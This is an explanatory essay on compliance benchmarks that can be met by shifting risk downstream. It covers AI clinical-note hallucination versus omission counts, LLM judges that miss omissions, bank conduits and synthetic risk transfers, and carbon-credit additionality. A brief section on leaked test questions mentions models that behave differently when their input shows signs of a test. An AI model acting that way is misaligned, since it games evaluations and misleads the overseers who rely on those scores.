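# Compliance benchmarks that can be met by shifting risk onto downstream users of AI systems

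## What does it mean to meet a safety benchmark while the risk moves to someone else?

A compliance benchmark is a test, score or ratio whose passing value counts as meeting a rule, a standard or a public commitment. Examples include a bank's capital ratio and a car's crash-test result. AI developers publish safety scores for their models, which customers and regulators can similarly treat as evidence that a system is fit to use. A firm can pass a benchmark by making its product less harmful, or by shifting more of the harm, deliberately or unknowingly, onto people the benchmark leaves out. The second method is a risk transfer, which is a change in who bears an expected harm, whether or not the total expected harm changes.

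Several parties usually stand between an AI model and the people it affects. The provider makes a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. A deployer builds that model into a product or runs it in its own work, and an end user uses the finished product. Deployers and end users together are the downstream users. Third parties neither supply nor use the system, but it can harm them. The European Union's AI Act also separates providers from deployers. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security practitioner, points out that a deployer takes on a provider's duties once it puts its own name on a high-risk system or repurposes another system for a high-risk use.

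### A worked example: software that writes up consultations

When software drafts the record of a medical consultation, for example, a provider supplies the language model, a software company builds the product, a clinic runs it, a doctor signs the note, and the patient bears the consequences. The company and the clinic are both deployers, the doctor is the end user, and the patient is a third party. *OmitEHR* (2026) defines two kinds of error in these notes. A hallucination is a statement that the patient's record does not support. An omission is important clinical information that the note leaves out.

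Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted both hallucinations and omissions. Doctors checked GPT-4's notes on 25 primary-care consultations against the transcripts, and marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. One version of the software (A) made 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions across the 25 notes. Another (B) made 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions. A benchmark that counts only hallucinations would rank B above A.

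A and B used the same model with different instructions and output formats, but this example treats them as successive releases from a provider whose safety benchmark is a hallucination count. The provider reports that major hallucinations fell from 8 per 100 notes with A to 4 with B. The change in expected harm depends on losses that the study did not measure in money, so the following figures are invented. One major hallucination in 20 gets past the doctor and does damage, costing the patient £5,000, the clinic £1,000 and the provider £2,000. The provider pays because a false sentence can be traced directly to the model. Only one major omission in 100 does damage, costing the patient and the clinic the same amounts but the provider nothing, because a missing line leaves nothing to trace and a doctor has signed the note. For simplicity, the software company loses nothing in either case.

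| Expected loss per 100 notes | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | £800 | £400 |
| Clinic | £400 | £600 |
| Patients | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Total | £3,200 | £4,000 |

The provider's score has improved and its expected loss has halved. The expected loss for the clinic and its patients has risen by 50%, and the total expected loss has risen by 25%.

All of this depends on how often omissions do harm. If one in 150 did harm instead of one in 100, the total would stay at £3,200, and below one in 200 even the clinic and the patients would gain. The published evidence does not settle the rate. Across the study's 450 notes, doctors graded 44% of hallucinations as major and 16.7% of omissions, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. A review, *Large language models in healthcare*, argues that leaving out a contraindication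 may do as much harm as inventing a fact, but *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors across 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a survey of 30 studies of medical summarising, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. The difference between one hallucination and two in 25 notes could also easily be luck.

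A benchmark can miss omissions even when its designers want to catch them. The standard automated check on such notes is a second language model, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted one known error in each of several hundred notes and measured how often such a judge scored the flawed note below a clean copy, with 0.5 being chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was something missing, even though half of the designs had explicit instructions to look for missing information. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluations, and a judge from a second model family did better on single notes, though it was also worse at detecting omissions than other errors. Three human audits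 that they cite found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes, so the automated check is weakest on the most common kind of error.

### Adding up the harm

The table is a small case of a general sum. For each party and each kind of harm, multiply the probability of the harm by the loss if it happens, and add up the products:

H = Σ (probability × loss), over all parties and all kinds of harm

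A benchmark covers some of these terms. Its test boundary separates the parties, uses and harms it counts from those it leaves out, which splits the sum into H_in (counted) and H_out (left out). In the example, H_in is the loss from hallucinations, which falls from £3,200 to £1,600, and H_out is the loss from omissions, which rises from zero to £2,400. Engineers use a related method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which lists the ways a process can go wrong and ranks them by how much they matter. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for AI-generated clinical text.

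A safety benchmark can leave out a whole group of victims as well as a kind of harm. Benchmarks for AI agents, systems that act through software tools such as email or a payment service, mostly test whether an agent will help someone hurt outsiders. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) compared four existing frameworks and found that none formally models the deployer as the victim. The safety filter they tested caught all 176 harmful scenarios in one benchmark of criminal misuse, but only 4 of 27 attacks they classed as harm to the deployer. An ordinary language model did about equally well on both (63% and 59%), so the gap came from the filter's hand-written rules, not from any special difficulty in protecting deployers. A firm that had looked only at the misuse benchmark would still not have known that the filter missed most attacks on deployers.

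When a firm reports a better score and a smaller risk of its own, the sum can have changed in four ways:

- Reduction: total harm falls. Release B would be a reduction if one omission in 500 did damage.
- Transfer at a constant total: other parties gain exactly the expected harm that the firm sheds, as they would at one omission in 150.
- Transfer with a higher total: other parties gain more than the firm sheds. This is the case in the table.
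- Apparent transfer: the records show the risk leaving the firm, but the firm still bears it. A contract might make the clinic liable for every hallucination, and the claims might come back to the provider anyway because the clinic could not pay them. (Banks did something similar before 2008 with separate vehicles whose losses they had guaranteed.)

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. If the rate of damaging omissions were between one in 200 and one in 150, total harm would fall but the clinic and patients would still be worse off, so B would be both a reduction and a transfer. A blind spot in a benchmark is also not enough to make a transfer. If the provider had also lost £2,000 on each damaging omission, its own expected loss would have risen from £800 to £1,200, and everyone would have been worse off under a bad measure.

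### Why effort goes to the measured task

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) stress that pushing too hard on a metric can fail in several distinct ways. The law gives a reason to expect that H_in will stop being a good guide to H once firms compete on it, but it doesn't predict who ends up with the harm.

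A model from labour economics fits the problem better. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. The worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ at a personal cost C, and the employer pays a bonus at rate α on the measured task. The worker adds effort to a task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Suppose both tasks draw on the same hours, so that C depends only on t₁ + t₂. An extra hour then adds the same amount to C on either task but earns α only on the measured one, so the worker spends every hour on the measured task.

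Holmstrom and Milgrom's first formal result concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and a job done without any care is worthless to her. The best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk. This assumes that people will put in some hours without a bonus. Their other example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

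If a provider's safety staff take the contractor's place and their bonus depends on the hallucination count, the model predicts that they will do too little work on omissions. This holds only where the two tasks compete. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. Some of the evidence on AI systems looks like this second case. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, a rewritten prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10; in another, a failed change of method raised both, to 25 and 47. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which an agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety score and almost no credit for helpfulness, yet adding safety requirements to a model's prompt raised both scores. The trade-off between hallucinations and omissions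 in the worked example is therefore possible without being typical, and a critic of a benchmark has to show that its measured and unmeasured tasks compete.

### Leaked questions and test-aware models

Firms can also get a misleadingly good score without moving any risk. If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score rises but its behavior in practice stays the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case from 1989, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. A model may also behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, in which case the score describes only its behavior under test.

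In either case the reported figure for H_in is wrong, whereas in a risk transfer it is right. Release B does hallucinate less, and repeating the test with fresh, secret questions would confirm it. This affects the choice of remedy, because better test security exposes a leak but does not reduce harm outside the test boundary.

### When the risk belongs with someone else

Transferring risk is not wrong in itself. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should place liability for accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid a harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimise the combined costs of injuries, preventing them, spreading losses and running the legal system. If the cheapest cost avoider is downstream, leaving the risk with the provider wastes money and may lead to avoidable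 deaths.

Suppose the clinic has a nurse check each of release B's notes against the transcript, at £6 a note, and that this prevents three quarters of the damage from omissions. Per 100 notes, the check costs £600 and saves £1,800. The total, including the check, drops from £4,000 to £2,800, below the £3,200 under release A. Patients and the provider are better off than under A, but the clinic is £500 worse off and has good reason to ask for a lower price.

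The calculation can have a different result. *Large language models in healthcare* warns that checking takes up time the software was supposed to save, and a clinic that has seen only the hallucination score has no reason to start checking. The clinic is also not obviously the cheapest preventer. By rewriting the prompts, Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions from 61 to none in one version of their own software, which was built on an OpenAI model, and slightly reduced hallucinations. On that evidence (25 notes per version), the cheapest preventer would be the software company between OpenAI and the clinic, whatever one thinks about who should answer for AI harms in general.

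### What has to be shown

Writers on AI policy often assert that compliance pushes risk downstream. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulation by risk category gives firms an incentive to "externalise risk to downstream users or intermediaries". *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) makes the related point that a model can meet its technical benchmarks and still cause harm inside the organisation that deploys it. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures a transfer of risk, and harm from a model that met its benchmarks is not in itself evidence that risk was transferred.

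To count as shifting risk, a case must meet three conditions. First, the measured harm must really have fallen in the tested configuration, meaning the exact combination of model, filters, instructions and tools that produced the score. Second, an identifiable party outside the test boundary must bear more expected harm than under the baseline, an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Third, the change that improved the score, or the effort that went into it, must also have left that party worse off. The shift need not be intentional. The clinical studies provide partial evidence. Asgari and colleagues found versions that trade one error for the other, and Fox and colleagues found that a common check would detect mainly one of those errors. Neither study traced the losses to clinics and patients, or found a provider choosing a release based on such a score.

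Whether a proven shift in risk is objectionable depends on how the total risk changed, and on whether the party now holding the risk knew about it and could do anything to prevent it.

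## How did banks meet capital rules while keeping or hiding the risk?

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which bankers call capital. Losses on loans come out of the capital first, so depositors are safe until it runs out. Regulators set a minimum for the capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The rules give each type of asset a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier types. A bank with the following assets and a minimum ratio of 8% needs £52 million of capital.

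| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | £200m | 0% | £0 |
| Mortgages | £300m | 50% | £150m |
| Company loans | £500m | 100% | £500m |
| Total | £1,000m | | £650m |

Suppose the bank has exactly £52 million of capital. It sells £100 million of its company loans to a separate company for cash, and guarantees the buyer against any loss on them. If £10 million of those loans go bad, the bank loses £10 million, just as it would have before the sale. If the rules treat the guarantee like the loans, the bank still needs £52 million of capital. If they ignore the guarantee, the bank's risk-weighted assets fall to £550 million and it needs only £44 million.

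Suppose instead that the rules count a tenth of the guaranteed amount, as American rules did from 2004. The bank then needs £44.8 million of capital, which leaves £7.2 million, enough to support £90 million of new company loans. Making those loans brings its ratio back to exactly 8%, but the same £52 million now has to absorb losses on £1,090 million of assets and guarantees, up from £1,000 million.

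### The conduits

Banks did this on a very large scale before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) traced what happened to the losses. Securitisation means turning a pool of loans into securities that investors can buy, and its traditional purpose was to pass the risk of the loans to those investors. The paper studied conduits, which were companies that banks set up to buy loans and securities lasting three to five years. Conduits paid for these by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that usually fell due within 30 days. Most buyers were money market funds, which seek very safe investments.

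A conduit therefore had to sell new paper every few weeks to repay the old. If it couldn't find buyers, its sponsor (usually the bank that had set it up) had to cover the repayment under its guarantee. Outstanding paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it exceeded the stock of US Treasury bills.

Sponsors used four forms of guarantee, which differed in strength and in how much capital they required.

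| Guarantee | What the sponsor promised | US capital charge before July 2004 | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | To repay maturing paper whatever the assets were worth | Same as for holding the assets | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | To repay maturing paper unless the assets were in default | None | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | The same, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | None | 19% | 7.4% |
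| Structured investment vehicle | Similar to liquidity, but the vehicle also issued longer-term debt with no guarantee | None | 7% | 16.6% |

The liquidity guarantee was by far the most popular kind because it protected investors almost as well as a credit guarantee without requiring the bank to hold capital against it. American regulators required no capital because, on paper, the guarantee covered only a shortage of cash, and investors would take the loss if the assets themselves defaulted. But the contracts defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments past a set threshold, and both usually happen slowly. Half of the outstanding paper had 28 days or less to run, so an investor who saw trouble coming could decline to reinvest when it matured and collect the full amount from the bank before the assets were officially in default.

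After Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles, failed in 2001, the American accounting standards board moved to put conduits back on bank balance sheets, and the conduit market stopped growing. In July 2004 bank regulators decided to leave conduit assets out of risk-weighted assets and set the capital charge for a liquidity guarantee at a tenth of the normal rate. From September 2004 to July 2007, conduit paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks grew from $500 billion to $900 billion. American banks also had to meet a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, with no risk weights. Most large banks kept conduit assets out of this ratio by selling outsiders a note that bore a conduit's expected loss. Because past default rates were so low, these notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets, and the banks kept the risk of a large loss.

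The timing suggests that the capital saving mattered, though credit was booming in those years for other reasons too. By comparison, regulators in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks there sponsored no conduits.

### Which banks used them

Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks over 2000–2006. A bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper averaged about 25% of its equity. This exposure fell by about 10 percentage points when a bank's ratio of equity to total assets rose by one standard deviation, so banks with less capital relative to their assets used the conduits more.

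The same test with the regulated, risk-weighted ratio gave a drop of only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. That result is still consistent with banks dodging the capital rules, because a bank that uses conduits to keep its regulated ratio steady will not show a low one. Acharya and colleagues cite Goodhart's law on this point. An explanation that fits even a weak result needs a separate check, which they supplied by looking at conduits with credit guarantees. These did much the same job for investors but saved no capital, and banks' use of them was unrelated to either ratio. If weakly capitalised banks had simply liked conduits as investments, they should have used this kind more as well. Anyone auditing a benchmark may therefore be more likely to find manipulation by checking a related measure that nobody is targeting than by checking the score a firm is trying to hit.

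The profits support the same conclusion. Conduits earned about 0.10% of assets a year, according to the few figures that banks published. If shareholders expect a return 5 percentage points above the riskless rate, holding 8% capital against those assets would have cost about 0.40% a year, and the conduits would have lost money. This estimate is rough because the earnings figures come from two banks, but the cost is about four times the earnings.

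### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, because it could no longer value them. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points above the US central bank's benchmark rate. Investors stopped renewing their paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

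Very few of those investors lost anything. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, none of it under a credit or liquidity guarantee. Total losses on conduit assets are unknown because the banks did not publish them. Assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, Acharya and colleagues estimated that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors $2 billion to $5 billion. Shareholders seem to have understood who was exposed. In the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank with conduit paper equal to its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a similar bank with none. There was no such gap in any of the previous seven months.

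The conduits are thus the clearest case of an apparent transfer. The risk left the regulated ratio and stayed with the bank.

Even so, depositors, other creditors and the governments that rescue banks were less protected than they would have been with the capital that the rules failed to require. Across the 30 largest sponsors, this missing capital averaged only 6% of the capital they had, but for the German bank Sachsen Landesbank it was 80%. That bank could not honour its guarantees, and on 17 August 2007 it became the first to need a bailout. An 8% capital charge on conduit assets would not have covered every loss, but Acharya and colleagues argue that it would mainly have stopped banks from setting up the conduits at all.

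### Implicit recourse

The conduit guarantees were mostly legal commitments. A bank can also rescue investors in loans it has sold when no contract requires it to, usually because it wants them to buy again. This is called implicit recourse, and it is harder for a regulator to count because it isn't written down. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the international capital standards, describes banks coming under pressure in the crisis to take assets back without a contractual duty.

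Calomiris and Mason, in *Credit Card Securitization and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2003), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examined the practice in credit-card lending and judged it less harshly than its critics did. They agreed that securitisation moved some risk out of the banks, that implicit recourse kept some of it in, and that the arrangement let banks avoid minimum capital requirements. They disagreed with the critics about the banks' motive, and tested two explanations for it.

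One possible explanation is that banks abused the safety net. Governments insure deposits and rescue failing banks, so a bank's owners keep the gains from extra risk while the public shares the losses. A bank exploiting this would hold as little capital as it could against the loans it had sold.

The other explanation is efficient contracting. A lender knows more about its borrowers than an outside investor does. If the lender bears the losses on loans it has sold, it has good reason to choose borrowers carefully, and investors can accept a lower return. On this view, the bank keeps the risk because it is the right party to hold that risk, and the rule it avoids required more capital than the loans warranted.

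The two explanations predict different amounts of capital. Calomiris and Mason found that banks set their capital in relation to all the loans they managed, including those they had sold, and according to how risky the market thought the banks were. This fits the efficient contracting explanation better, and Calomiris and Mason concluded that regulators' worries were overstated.

The credit-card paper's argument applies less well to the conduits. Acharya and colleagues accept that a guarantee gives a sponsor reason to screen assets, but point out that in standard theory the seller keeps only part of the risk, rather than nearly all of it, unless most of the assets are poor. Banks with less equity also used liquidity guarantees more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if banks were voluntarily holding capital against everything they had guaranteed. The credit-card paper appeared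 four years before the crisis, so its evidence comes from a period when nobody had to honour guarantees on such a scale. It still shows that avoiding a rule does not necessarily cause harm, because a bank that sidesteps a capital requirement may hold enough capital anyway, even though the benchmark becomes less informative.

### Choosing the riskiest assets in a class

With the conduits, a guarantee returned the risk to the banks. Other ways of meeting a capital rule do move risk to someone else, and one of them requires only choosing carefully which assets to buy. Any rule that sorts assets into classes gives every asset in a class the same weight, although some are riskier than others and usually pay more.

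A hypothetical insurer has £100 million of bonds and £4 million of capital. In a bad year the bonds lose £10 million. The owners lose their £4 million, and the policyholders lose the other £6 million. A bad year comes once in 200 years if the insurer holds the safest bonds in their class and once in 50 if it holds the riskiest, but the required capital is the same.

| Per year | Safest bonds in the class | Riskiest bonds in the class |
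|---|---|---|
| Owners' expected loss | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| Policyholders' expected loss | £30,000 | £120,000 |
| Extra interest to the owners | – | £300,000 |

The owners gain by switching, while the policyholders' expected loss quadruples without compensation. An auditor who recalculated the ratio would find it correct, and the switch requires no guarantee and moves no assets off the books.

Banks' holdings of eurozone government bonds carried a risk weight of zero whichever country issued them, so a bank could move from safer governments' bonds to riskier ones without needing more capital. When some of those governments ran into financial trouble in 2009–2010, the damage to each bank depended on which bonds it held. Acharya and colleagues note that these holdings counted in the ratio of equity to total assets but not in the risk-weighted capital ratio.

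### Passing liabilities to an affiliate

An insurer can also move its obligations to a company in the same group that faces weaker capital requirements. It does this through reinsurance, the common practice of paying another insurer to take over some of the risk from its policies. Economists call this use of reinsurance shadow insurance.

Suppose an insurer owes its policyholders £1,000 million and must hold £80 million of capital. It transfers half of these obligations to an affiliate in a place that requires only £10 million of capital for them. The insurer now needs £40 million, so the group needs £50 million in total and the owners can withdraw £30 million. The insurer's own capital ratio is still 8%. If claims then exceed expectations by £70 million, the group's remaining capital will fall £20 million short, and policyholders or whatever public scheme protects them will bear that loss.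 The original £80 million would have covered all the excess claims.

As with a conduit, the obligation never leaves the group. But in the example the owners have taken money out, so policyholders bear a loss that would have fallen on the owners. A regulator who looks only at the insurer will miss this change, which is immediately visible in the combined accounts of the whole group.

### Synthetic risk transfers

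Since the crisis, banks have increasingly used synthetic risk transfers, which fall between these cases. The bank keeps a pool of loans on its books and pays investors, mostly private funds, to cover part of the losses.

An example in the BIS Quarterly Review's *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, begins with €1 billion of loans at a 65% risk weight, or €650 million of risk-weighted assets. The bank divides the losses into slices, known as tranches:

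- The bank keeps the first 1% of losses (€10 million), which the rules weight at 1,250%. This adds €125 million to its risk-weighted assets.
- Investors cover the next 7% (€70 million). The bank's risk weight on this slice is zero.
- The bank keeps the last 92% (€920 million), which is unlikely to suffer losses and has a weight of 15%. This adds €138 million.

Risk-weighted assets fall to €263 million. The bank pays the investors 7% a year on their €70 million, about €5 million, which reduces its income on the loans from €30 million to €25 million. Since it needs about 60% less capital, its income as a share of risk-weighted assets rises from about 5% to about 10%.

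Unlike the conduits' investors, these investors can lose substantial sums. If the loans lose €50 million, the investors pay €40 million of it. They have usually put up cash or other collateral at the start, so the bank does not have to collect the money from them later. If the loans lose €120 million, the investors lose their whole €70 million and the bank loses €50 million.

By the end of 2024, such deals protected almost €800 billion of loans, and investors bought more than four times as much of the risk that year as in 2016. The protected loans made up 2% or less of all bank loans in the European Union, the United States, Britain and Canada. The capital relief averaged about 0.4 percentage points of the capital ratio in banking sectors where that ratio averaged 14% to 16%.

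*Recycling Risk*, an International Monetary Fund staff paper by Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues (2025), shows how transferring loan risk to investors can increase the money available to cover losses. A bank might have to set aside $12.0 for $100 of American company loans. After a transfer, it sets aside $3.8 and investors put up $11, for a total of $14.8. Fees take about $0.5 a year. Cortes and colleagues warn that the investors' money is weaker protection than bank capital because the investors may have borrowed it.

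The larger total also lasts only while the bank leaves the freed capital unused. Osberghaus and Schepens, in *Synthetic but how much risk transfer*, used loan records from the European Central Bank's credit register and found that banks that transferred more risk made more new loans. Their risk-weighted capital ratios did not change, while their ratios of capital to unweighted assets fell. As in the worked example at the start of this section, the banks used the relief to lend more on the same capital.

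The banks also considered the capital rules when choosing which loans to transfer. European rules require less capital for loans to firms with revenue of up to €50 million a year. A loan to a firm just above that limit has a risk weight about 15 percentage points higher than a loan to a firm just below it, although the two firms are probably about equally risky. Osberghaus and Schepens found that being above the limit made a loan up to 70% more likely to be included in a transfer. Banks were transferring loans that required a lot of capital relative to their real risk and keeping those that required little. This is the reverse of the insurer's choice of bonds, and it leaves the bank with more risk for each euro of required capital.

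Osberghaus and Schepens also found that banks paid less attention to borrowers once someone else was covering the losses. They measured attention by how often a bank revised its estimate of a firm's chance of default, and compared it with other banks lending to the same firm. After a transfer, revisions became 12% to 28% less frequent, and the decline was steeper when the bank had transferred its whole exposure to the firm. Banks that had transferred risk recorded fewer deteriorations than other lenders to the same firm, but just as many improvements. If these firms do become more likely to default because banks monitor them less, the investors will bear much of the loss. The BIS Quarterly Review is less worried, because the bank still holds the largest slice and wants to sell to the same investors again, and some jurisdictions, including the EU, oblige it to keep a stake. It reports no evidence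 so far that lending standards have slipped, but those standards apply when a loan is made and don't cover how closely the bank monitors the borrower afterwards.

### Banks that lend to the investors

Risk can also return to the banks when investors borrow from them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026) gives an example of a fund that buys $100 of notes tied to a bank's loans. The fund puts in $40 of its own money and borrows $60 from a second bank, with the notes as security. If losses on the loans then reduce the notes' value to $30, the fund loses its $40 and still owes $60. If it has no other assets, the second bank loses $30. The first bank's capital relief was justified, since it had no further claim to meet. But part of the risk had only moved from one bank to another, and the second bank may hold less capital against its loan than the first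 one saved. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, calls such loops "circles of risk".

The deals are private, so it is uncertain how much risk circulates in this way. British supervisors questioned a group of large banks and found that such lending was associated with about 10% of the global market, and that some of the lenders held too little capital against it. The BIS Quarterly Review estimates the investors' total borrowing at around €10 billion, assuming that half of the funds able to borrow do so, and describes the risk as modest for now. It adds that lenders typically advance only 40% to 60% of a note's value. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is more critical. According to a trade-press report, *FSB warns of ‘circles of risks’ in bank risk transfer deals*, it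 believes that bank lending to private credit funds is undermining the integrity of the transfers.

It would be worse if the bank buying the protection also lent the investor the money to provide it. The bank would then be financing its own capital relief, and a large enough loss would come back to it, as happened with the conduits. Cortes and colleagues cite an ESRB report that this happens in some cases, while the Basel Committee writes that supervisors know of no such lending, apart from a survey in which one bank may have been doing it. Osberghaus and Schepens found that banks were 57% to 66% more likely to sell a transfer to an investor they already had a lending relationship with. This is consistent with banks financing their own protection but doesn't prove it, since a bank may prefer to deal with funds it knows, and a loan to a fund does not necessarily finance any particular deal.

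Protection also expires, typically after three to five years according to Cortes and colleagues, and a bank that wants to keep lending at the same level then needs a new deal. In a recession, investors may demand a much higher price or refuse altogether, and the ten largest investors hold over 75% of the banks' outstanding exposure. ESRB (2025) warned that when an insurer backs a deal with a promise instead of cash, the bank would lose its capital relief if the insurer's credit rating fell below the required minimum, most likely in a severe downturn. The bank would then need more capital just as its loans were going bad. Synthetic transfers had no serious trouble during the Covid-19 market turmoil, but in their present form they have not yet been through a long credit downturn.

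## How can a credit scheme be satisfied on paper, and what would that mean for AI safety credits?

A bank must meet its capital ratio with its own capital and assets, but under a credit scheme a firm can meet its obligation by paying for an improvement someone else made. A credit is a certified unit of good performance that its holder can count towards its obligation or sell. The usual argument for such schemes is that they reduce costs. If one factory can cut a tonne of carbon dioxide for £10 and another can do it for £100, it is cheaper for the second to pay the first, and the effect on the climate is the same.

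A forest owner can earn carbon credits by promising not to fell some trees. The owner first estimates the baseline, in this case the emissions expected without the promise. An auditor checks the estimate, and later checks what happened to the forest. A registry then issues one numbered credit for each tonne by which emissions fell below the baseline. The owner sells the credits, and a buyer who uses one to meet an obligation cancels it in the registry so that nobody can use it again.

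Bornstein and Bedi (2026) explain in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that credits differ from the allowances in a cap-and-trade system, where a government fixes the total number of allowances and firms can only trade existing ones. In a credit programme, anyone who beats the baseline creates new credits, so the total has no limit and emissions can rise as more firms join. Mistakes also do more harm in a credit programme, because a credit issued in error permits additional pollution, whereas giving one firm too many allowances under a fixed cap benefits that firm at the expense of others.

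### How 100 credits can stand for 20 tonnes

In this invented example, the forest owner's baseline is 300 tonnes. Actual emissions are 200 tonnes, so the registry issues 100 credits. A cement plant with a legal limit of 100 tonnes buys them all and emits 200 tonnes.

But part of the forest was too steep to log at a profit, so the owner would have released only 240 tonnes without the scheme. This means 60 of the 100 tonnes credited fail the test of additionality, which requires that the reduction would not have happened otherwise. Timber buyers also turn to a neighbouring forest, where extra felling releases 20 tonnes. Harm that moves elsewhere in this way is called leakage. The real reduction is 100 − 60 − 20 = 20 tonnes.

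| Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Without the scheme | With the scheme | Real change | Change in the official accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest owner | 240 | 200 | −40 | −100 |
| Extra felling next door | 0 | 20 | +20 | Not counted |
| Cement works | 100 | 200 | +100 | +100 |
| Total | 340 | 420 | +80 | 0 |

The cement works has complied with the law, but emissions are 80 tonnes higher, which leaves everyone exposed to climate change worse off. An auditor who returned to the forest would still find that it had released 200 tonnes. More generally, if a fraction r of each credit is real and buyers use N credits to emit more, total emissions rise by N × (1 − r). Even perfect credits (r = 1) only hold the total steady.

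Double counting would raise emissions further. If the owner also sold the same 100 credits through a second registry to another cement works, that buyer could emit 100 tonnes more, and total emissions would rise by 180 tonnes instead of 80.

Critics have long complained that forest projects overstate their baselines, and the incentives make this likely. Owners know more about their plans than an auditor does, and those who never meant to fell their trees can supply credits most cheaply. A high baseline gives the seller more credits and the buyer a lower price, so neither has a reason to object. Nobody can observe how much forest would have been lost without the project, so the best available check is to measure losses in unprotected forests with similar slopes, roads and histories of clearing. If loggers move from the protected forest to one of these comparison forests, the project will look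 more effective than it was.

Using a firm's own past as the baseline can also discourage early improvement. Bornstein and Bedi describe grandfathering, in which each firm's free allowances equal its historical emissions multiplied by a factor below one. A firm that has already cut its emissions gets fewer allowances than one that hasn't, so a firm that expects such a scheme has a reason to delay cutting them. Similarly, an AI provider whose credits depended on beating its own previous model would benefit if that model had been unsafe.

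### Credit for a feature that nobody uses

A scheme can also give credit for something that exists but makes little difference. Suppose a fuel-economy rule limits a carmaker's fleet to an average of 7 litres of petrol per 100 km, and all its cars use 8. The carmaker fits half of them with parts that let them also run on ethanol. The rule assumes these cars will use ethanol half the time, so it counts each at 4 litres. The official average falls to 6 litres, and the carmaker can sell the spare litre as credits to a rival whose cars exceed the limit.

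If owners fill up with ethanol only one time in 50, the fleet really averages 7.92 litres. The parts are in the cars and work as claimed, so inspecting the cars would not reveal the problem. An inspector would have to find out what drivers put in the tank.

An AI safety credit could fail in the same way if providers earned it for supplying a safety filter that their customers can switch off. A credit based on the share of real requests that pass through the filter would be harder to earn without reducing any harm.

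### Auctions and allowances for AI

Proposals for AI regulation have already borrowed from these markets. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, start with a regulator that sets a minimum safety score and bans any model below it. They show that a firm facing only this rule will spend just enough to reach the minimum, or stay out of the market if that costs more than the model is worth. To encourage more, their regulator would put the approved models into random pairs and reward the higher-scoring model in each pair, perhaps with a tax credit or a faster review. A firm's best spending on safety is then

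b = p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Here p is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the reward is worth to the firm, and F(v) is the share of competitors that value it less, which is also the firm's chance of winning. Suppose firms' valuations are spread evenly between zero and £50 million, and one firm values the reward at £20 million. Its chance of winning is 40%, so v·F(v) is £8 million. The integral is £4 million, and the firm spends £4 million more than the minimum requires.

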